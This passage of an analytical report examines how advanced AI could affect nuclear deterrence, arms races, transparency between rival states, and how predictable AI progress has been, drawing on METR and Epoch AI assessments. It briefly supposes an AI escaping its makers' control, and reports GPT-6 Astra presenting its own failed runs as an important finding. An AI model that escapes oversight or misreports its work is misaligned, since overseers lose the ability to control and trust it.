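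Even a tenfold saving looks hard on Pimpale's own figures. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for 21–22%. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut building and launch costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could. A device for measuring which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand, because makers spread design and testing costs over few sales. He also expects larger savings on defence products, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs.

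Pimpale and Sanchez disagree more fundamentally about whether satellites can help find submarines. Pimpale relies on research showing that radar can detect the wakes of moving submarines in certain conditions, and he notes that lasers can reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Sanchez doubts that space-based sensors offer a real improvement. If Sanchez is right, an attacker could use cheaper satellites to build a larger network and still miss the submarines.

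### When defenders have too little time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, mostly agree with Fearon. They expect deterrence to survive as long as states can respond to each other's advances. But they told 80,000 Hours that if AI improves faster than states can adapt, one side's weapons could at times be exposed. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

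A state that built thousands of satellites or filled an ocean with sensors would give its rivals years of warning, but it might give none if it only improved its software for analysing the images and signals it already collects. Russia's and China's truck-mounted missiles may therefore be more exposed to a sudden advance than submarines are, because finding them depends largely on searching data for patterns.

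An attacker may also gain from an imperfect strike. Fearon concedes that AI could improve a state's chances against its rival's present forces and reduce the damage from retaliation. He still thinks a planned attack would be unlikely, since few leaders would find the gain worth the risk, and he expects the rival to restore its defences. In the meantime, the two sides might enter a costly arms race, and each might fear in a crisis that the other was about to strike. Some ways of protecting nuclear forces, such as driving missile trucks faster or letting junior officers authorise a launch, also make accidents more likely.

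His concession matters for the auction. In the invented example, the stronger side would accept a 2% risk of nuclear war because it would lose 100 in the war. If AI cut that loss to 10, that side would accept a risk of about 20% and could outbid its rival, which would accept only 10%. American policymakers have long thought limiting damage in this way worthwhile, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that even a few surviving warheads would do enough damage to deter. If the policymakers are right, AI could shift bargaining power between nuclear states well before it made a disarming strike possible.

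Fearon also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People had trouble imagining viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

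The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the threat is probable. Some of Fearon's limits, such as the private coin flip, also hold against any intelligence that cannot see the coin. The reply is a stronger objection to his list of countermeasures, because people can prepare only for methods they have thought of. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. Deterrence works on governments that have cities to lose, and an AI that had escaped its makers' control might not have any.

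### Slow organisations

A brilliant design for a drone swarm would have no effect until factories built it and armed forces learned to use it. Fearon stresses that this takes thousands of small decisions by people with different interests and information. He argues that more intelligence cannot remove all of the conflicts among them. He cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics that proves no voting rule can combine people's preferences while meeting a few modest conditions of fairness and consistency.

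In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. A normal technology can still be very important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. Their view is meant as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. For a navy, the equivalents might be software that picks out fainter engine noise, a sonar set that uses the software, and a fleet that has retrained its crews and rewritten its plans around the new sonar. In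 slides on *AI as Normal Technology* prepared for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

The argument therefore allows for rapid progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that it was strange for readers to warm to their thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. They asked how good people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds about the future of AI. Likewise, the far more capable systems of 2026 don't by themselves refute a claim about adoption. Figures on how quickly firms and armies are adopting those systems would be a better test.

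Richard Danzig made the same point about militaries to Pruet and colleagues, comparing an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Attacking a nuclear power would probably be among the slowest uses of AI to arrive, because commanders would have to rewrite doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target.

But slow adoption can also weaken deterrence, because Fearon's countermeasures have to get through ministries and budgets too, and a defender that reacts slowly stays exposed for longer. Simple measures such as netting and decoys reduce this problem, since an army can adopt them faster than its rival can rebuild its forces around AI. A rival's slow adoption offers less protection where a small, secretive team can use new software on its own, as an intelligence agency might when analysing satellite images.

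### Weapons and propaganda in many hands

Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups than about conquest. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States have reasons not to use biological weapons, including fear of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own populations. But a government cannot threaten retaliation against attackers it cannot identify, and a small group can adopt a new tool without retraining an army.

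Making and spreading a chemical or biological agent on a large scale is difficult and may attract attention, which has so far hindered would-be attackers. A disease that spread by itself would remove much of that obstacle. Experts disagree about whether anyone can deliberately design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, according to a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler that Fearon cites. Fearon hopes AI will also be good at designing vaccines. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate on controls, as Washington and Moscow came to do against the spread of nuclear weapons, though biological research would be much harder to police because it has so many legitimate uses.

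He also expects AI to help individuals, groups and governments run more effective propaganda. He doubts that it could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and thinks it is more likely to increase division and distrust, as social media has already done in democracies. Governments would then struggle to organise any large common effort, including one to deal with AI. An international agreement to limit such propaganda is even less likely than one on pathogens, because states would be tempted to use it themselves.

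## The view that uncertainty itself is the danger

Fearon and the critics of racing disagree about what AI will be able to do, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes while nobody knows. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her essay in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in the years before AGI arrives, when they cannot judge one another's capabilities or intentions. Progress that rivals can observe could therefore be safer than hidden progress, even if it is faster.

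### The security dilemma

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether its neighbour's weapons are for defence assumes the worst and arms too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, identified two conditions that ease the problem: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Fixed fortresses meet both conditions, since they are hard to overrun and cannot be used to invade.

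AI meets the second condition poorly. The same system can serve a hospital or a missile command, and Kreps notes that the evidence of progress is in code, datasets and private data centres. Companies also lead much of the most advanced work, so a commercial decision could start an escalation that no government chose. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each deeply unsure of the other, went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

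She expects AGI to reduce the confusion once it arrives. It could simulate how sanctions would hurt an economy, how a blockade would affect a country's domestic politics, or whether a proxy war would spread. Governments and companies would run their own simulators but agree on common assumptions and formats. If rivals' simulators gave similar forecasts of a move's consequences, leaders would be less likely to misread one another.

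The nuclear comparison doesn't fit this argument very well. The atomic bomb arrived in 1945, and all the crises Kreps lists came after it. The most dangerous years of AI could likewise follow AGI. Clear information also doesn't solve the commitment problem, because in Powell's account a declining state attacks even when both sides know the odds. Jervis found cooperation more likely when a state gains little by exploiting the other and loses little by being exploited. If AGI made betrayal decisive, seeing a rival's progress clearly might only confirm a state's fears.

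### If AGI is near, or progress is hidden

Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which puts it between 2040 and 2055. Speeding up its development could therefore remove many dangerous years. As an invented example, if ambiguity creates a 2% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. But moving four times as fast also makes power shift faster. If that pushed the yearly risk above about 8%, the shorter wait would be more dangerous.

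Other contributors to the collection expect AGI sooner. Brundage's forecast for computer-based work is the end of 2027, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume the early to mid-2030s, and Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. On any of these dates, there is a shorter ambiguous period for acceleration to skip and less time to agree on shared simulations. Pruet and colleagues observe that much of the argument about timing is now over two years versus ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. Ambiguity could still be dangerous on a short timeline, but acceleration would do less to reduce it.

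Secrecy is a bigger problem for her argument. Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if the designs stay private. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on games in which players acted out an AI race, noted that AI research had gone from very open to much more secretive within several years. Ding (2026) describes a later case in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement included test results, so outsiders got the sort of signal Kreps wants, but only when the company decided to release it.

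Test results can also mislead. Pruet and colleagues point out that current models can solve harder problems when they have more computing power to reason with, so a model that fails a task with little computing power may succeed with more. They propose tracking how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would take to redirect its computing power in an emergency. Rivals could use those figures to judge each other's capacity, but not to learn what the AI had discovered.

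Discoveries made inside a data centre would also lack the warning signs that rivals used to get from large research projects. Pruet and colleagues think new signs might replace them, but analysts would have to learn what to look for.

Kreps compares fast, visible progress with slow, hidden progress. Fast, hidden progress would be worse than either, since rivals would have neither information nor time. Slow, visible progress would give rivals both, and her essay offers little reason to prefer fast progress to that.

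### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities, and that these beliefs can prevent an attack as well as cause one. For example, Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to copy it and use it better. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

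Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack, which could range from missiles to sabotage, cyberattack and assassination.

| Approach | What a state does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Defends, hides and hardens its facilities, and builds spares | It pays in advance, and an attacker can choose any weak point that remains |
| Threaten | Promises to retaliate | The attacker may doubt the threat, or expect to hide its part in the attack |
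| Reassure | Shares technology, opens some work to view, or leaves its facilities vulnerable | Reputations change slowly, and a state can go back on its promises |

A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss. Reassurance works differently, by making peace look better. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. Even without fully convincing them, raising their confidence might keep them from starting a war, though the paper doesn't claim that this is the most promising option.

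The approaches can work against each other. Hiding a data centre protects it but adds to the ambiguity that worries Kreps. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but makes the rival stronger. Mueller therefore favours measures with few side effects, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace covert attacks. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. That is difficult for Washington, because AI companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment, and they shape opinion more than the government does.

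Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence. He argues that leaders tend to avoid war when they know the risks are large, so a less predictable world need not be much more violent. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. That is a large exception, because many people who warn about AI are trying to persuade leaders of this.

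### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technologies, reaches the opposite conclusion to Kreps. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that uncertainty about AI will last and gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Governments do not know what AI will be able to do next year or what their rivals have learned. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. New weapons also perform unexpectedly in war, as tanks, radar and small drones did. A state that stakes its future on winning an AI race is therefore gambling, and both sides would do better with an arrangement that offered security at less risk.

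In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that states prepare to switch to cooperation later, when the dangers are harder to ignore. He doesn't expect them to stop competing now. He thinks the long-term order of AI's achievements is easier to predict than what AI will achieve next year, since each achievement depends on earlier ones. Secure software would come first, followed by ways for states to check one another's weapons without exposing secrets, then very fast manufacturing, and finally defensive weapons on a huge scale.

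But if the defences come last, they may arrive after the years when a preventive attack is most tempting. The leading state would also have to give up its chance of dominance just as its lead became large, and its rival would have to trust it to do so.

Cooperation of this kind also depends on neither side becoming sure that it will win. Drexler warns that a state facing certain defeat might resort to nuclear weapons. It could detonate one high above the sea near its rival's coast, producing an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy unprotected data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly harming people. He thinks the state might gamble that its rival would respond in a similar way rather than attack its cities.

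Kreps and Drexler therefore expect clarity to have different effects, and either is possible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that trade safety for speed in a race to deploy a dangerous military technology. When these states learn their rivals' capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but a close race can become more dangerous. However, the model is about accidents, and a wide gap that ends a race might also frighten the weaker state into attacking.

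### Caution or a first strike

Whether uncertainty makes a leader cautious depends on what the leader is uncertain about. Leaders have a reason to wait if they doubt an attack would work, but a reason to attack if they are unsure what a rival will become if nobody stops it. In the earlier bargaining example, a state certain of a steep fall in its power went to war. It would wait if it thought victory had less than about a 57% chance of stopping its rival for good, assuming that a rival it only delayed would still take all of tomorrow's prize.

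Most of Drexler's uncertainties are about how a race or a war would turn out, which gives states a reason to be cautious. Kreps worries more about hidden capabilities and intentions, which can give them a reason to attack. A secret laboratory can create both kinds of doubt, because a rival doesn't know how far the work there has got or whether bombing the known sites would stop it.

Contradictory advice may also produce only a temporary calm. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Pruet and colleagues that leaders hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Experts also disagree about how AI will affect science. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow it down by making flawed theories more useful for prediction, so that researchers keep them for longer. Microsoft's chief executive wants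 to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues point out that lasers and hypersonic missiles are unpredictable too, but not so unpredictable that experts argue about whether small groups could undermine states.

With advice this divided, costly preparation looks premature. Pruet and colleagues warn that the resulting inaction may have created a period of "false stability". If so, peace would have little to do with the prudence Drexler hopes for, and governments would have no plans for a sudden breakthrough. The interviewees came from American institutions, so the interviews are not direct evidence of what leaders in Beijing are hearing.

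### Does competition permit transparency?

Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself, because it makes rivals careless. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors think the outcome of his dispute with Kreps will probably depend on whether he is right about the effects of competition, and whether competition also makes transparency less likely. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress while others hide theirs may lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests small steps that rivals could verify by tracking computing power and energy use, without intrusive inspection.

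Companies already face a version of this problem. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can warn the public so that others can prepare. But a competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Over a range of cases, doubling the reward for reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the competitor speed up. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent one.

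Ding cannot show that Anthropic's April warning changed any rival's plans. But laboratories evidently do react to hints of one another's progress. OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two competing firms would hold AI development to the pace of safety research. The firms share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, and each sees the other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the delay is six months and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the risk of disaster is low enough, transparency cannot sustain restraint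 because racing is still more profitable. If the risk is high enough, restraint can last despite long delays. At risk levels in between, restraint can last only if the delay is short. In all three cases, both firms may still end up racing.

Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the transparency Kreps favours would matter most where the danger is serious but not overwhelming. Even in that case, a small increase in transparency could make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first discourage a firm from stopping, because the firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when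 detection is fast enough, so the gradual steps Kreps favours could lead to a period when each side waits for the other to stop.

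## How predictable AI progress has been

How much states have to fear from unpredictable AI progress depends partly on how unpredictable it is. Some AI forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. It could be hard to predict how fast AI gains abilities, which abilities it gains, or how soon those abilities have effects outside the laboratory.

### Forecasts that ran slow

Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It is too early to check that forecast, but opinion has since shifted so much that anyone who planned around 2047 would have had to rethink within three years. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

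Forecasts over months are easier to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then sees which ones AI agents can finish. For years, the length of task that agents could complete reliably doubled about every seven months. By early 2026 it was doubling every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had not expected such a clear trend in the first place. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3 in a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 11.

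Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published predictions for software agents in early 2026 and revised them a month later because agents were already improving faster than she had predicted. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that the tasks agents could complete grew from five hours long to twelve in ten weeks. At the old rate, they would have grown to a little over six hours.

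Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected progress to run 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about two times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI advances very quickly.

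This list probably makes forecasters look more one-sided than they were, because commentators tend to collect underestimates. People who work with AI have also overestimated it. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, and that developers' estimates of how much AI helped could be quite unreliable. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

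### A straight line with breaks in it

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since then. The table compares some of the records with the scores expected at that rate, starting from the first of them.

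| Model | Released | Score | Line at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

The line fits the scores slightly better than it otherwise would because Epoch calculated its slope after seeing most of them. Still, progress was remarkably steady until Claude Fable 5.2 scored seven points above the line, about six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but warn that it is one data point.

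Models without reasoning were improving by only 6 points a year. A forecaster in mid-2024 who extended that trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted a score of 142 for June 2026, about 20 points too low. The trend predicted progress well except across breaks.

It is also hard to tell what sort of curve AI progress is following. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a test in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that the speed-up may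 be mostly in programming and mathematics, because computers can check the answers there and companies can train models on them.

Even the supply of computing power, which Pruet and colleagues thought analysts could estimate, has grown unevenly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Inside Anthropic

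The best evidence of another break comes from a single company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on released and unreleased models. The METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration.

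Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which would fit a decade of progress at the old pace into about three and a half years. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Two possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, and that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

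METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz takes them as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

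The redactions also matter for relations between states. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. A foreign government without spies at Anthropic would see only the released models, so it could miss the acceleration or, if it assumed the worst about what was hidden, overestimate it.

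Anthropic itself may have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Doubling the pace of progress may take far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

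1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments on computers. If the two matter equally, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises her guess to about ten times.

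Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. Cotra argues that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The second step depends heavily on how much researchers' work is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If researchers' work mattered twice as much, that work would have to increase only about three to five times. The staff's estimates are also the kind that METR's study of developers found unreliable. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

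### Sudden proofs and failed tasks

Mathematics provides some of the clearest examples of abrupt gains. OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical foundation for the kind of theories physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and physicists affirmed a computer-checked version in November 2026 (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). A forecaster could have seen from rising scores on mathematics tests that AI was getting closer to results like this, but not when one would come.

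Steady improvement can look sudden when the result is all or nothing, as Pruet and colleagues argued about military planning. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, for example, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty within six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Progress is also uneven. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The gap between performance on tests and on ordinary work is larger. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate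 Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back.

GPT-6 Astra made one serious mistake when it ran an experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates its own chart work.

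In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. A government that judged a rival's AI by its index score alone could overestimate how much ordinary work that AI can do.

A single model's results can also vary widely between tests. Claude Fable 5 set a record on the index in June 2026. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it completed 15.8% of freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept. It met every requirement on only 3% of tasks in a test built from weeks-long office projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

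The freelance figure had been 2.5% eight months earlier, according to The Decoder. Some of the rise may be due to better tools around the models, including a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work. But such figures can also rise quickly without any leap in ability. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 90%, the model completes 12% of projects perfectly, compared with 36% if it is 95% and 82% if it is 99%. Real requirements differ in difficulty, so the rise would be less sharp, but a small gain in reliability could still make AI useful for many jobs at about the same time.

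### Worn-out tests

Standard tests of AI, called benchmarks, stop being informative once models get almost everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). A far more capable successor could hardly score higher.

AI progress can seem to stop on an old test and then leap when a harder one replaces it, because scores rise little once a model can answer most of the questions. For its index of mathematical ability, Epoch assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. On a standard question, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance is 95% if its ability is three units higher and 99% if it is five units higher, so the last two units,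 though a large improvement, add only four percentage points.

Combining many tests reduces this problem, but the combined score is only as good as the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for the test. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four. Scores can also change after publication. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index, while Bogaart and colleagues later gave it 169. At the usual rate, those three points equal more than two months of progress, so a small lead by one company or country means little.

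### From the laboratory to company accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if it improves fast. The accelerating growth of AI sales may be weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because Anthropic, which is growing faster than OpenAI, makes up a rising share of the total. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. He also reports that OpenAI has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times.

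That can make overall growth accelerate even if neither company's does. If one firm has sales of $10 billion that grow 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion that grow tenfold, their combined sales will grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

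Profits have yet to follow. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo studied 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms and found flat profit margins. Competition can pass savings on to customers, so flat margins alone would prove little. Revenue per worker was also flat after inflation, which is harder to reconcile with a large rise in productivity.

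So far, this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hong and colleagues instead think the economic effect lags because a person still has to check and repair work that meets only 65% of the requirements. They expect the effect to grow a lot as models become good enough at one task after another and companies hand those tasks over. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect training, regulation and old habits to keep slowing that growth even then.

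Hackers and intelligence agencies can use AI without retraining a large workforce, so company accounts are a poor guide to what they can do with it. In an offline experiment, Epoch's researchers used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart found that the best downloadable models match the cybersecurity scores of the top private models from six or seven months earlier. A dangerous ability could therefore spread widely before it visibly affected the economy.

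### Telling gradual progress from abrupt progress

The next records on Epoch's index will help show whether AI progress has sped up. The line in the table above reaches 174, Claude Fable 5.2's score, in about May 2027. If the record is still close to 174 then, the November jump was probably a temporary lead over a steady trend. If AI has been improving at twice the old rate since November, the record will be about 188 by then.

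Even 188 could fit a new, steeper straight line, which planners could use as they might have used the old one. Growth that keeps getting steeper would be better evidence for the abrupt case.

| What to watch | Favours gradual progress | Favours abrupt progress |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated outside assessments of the leading companies | The speed-up levels off | Each assessment finds a larger speed-up |
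| Work that computers cannot grade | Models improve a little with each release | Models go from failing most tasks to passing most within months |
| Unreleased models | They are slightly better than released ones | They are far ahead, or can do things released models cannot |
| Revenue per worker outside technology firms | It rises slowly, one industry at a time | It rises quickly in many industries at once |

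Governments can follow the work tests and revenue figures from public sources. To learn how fast a company is advancing in private, they would need the kind of access Anthropic gave METR, which a company is unlikely to give to a rival government.

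## Whether sudden shifts in power have caused wars

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a large lead in AI has to choose between fighting now and bargaining later from a weaker position. States have faced that choice before, over rivals' armies, railways and atomic bombs, and political scientists have tried to work out how often they chose war.

### Rising and declining powers

In the best-known count, the political scientist Graham Allison found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war, according to the Belfer Center's summary of his 2017 book, *Destined for War*. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany in Europe since 1990.

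Hanania (2021) points out that a naive reader would infer a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the cases are taken at face value, with only 16 of them the margin of error runs from about 48% to 93%. The 75% also covers a whole rivalry, which can last for generations. Spread over 50 years, it amounts to less than 3% a year.

Hanania objects that Allison's definitions are unclear, that he leaves out other causes of war, and that his choice of cases is biased. Rivalries that faded are easier to overlook than those that ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes a project still compiling its measures of national power, which suggests that Allison's team chose the cases more by judgement than by a fixed measure. Allison concedes that he may have too few cases for statistical analysis, and says he wants to prevent a war rather than predict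 one.

Other explanations fit the same cases. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* reports that nine of the ten rivalries involving alliances led to war, compared with three of the six without. That gap could easily be due to chance too. When the rivalry began may matter more, since both rivalries that began after the invention of nuclear weapons stayed peaceful, while 12 of the other 14 led to war.

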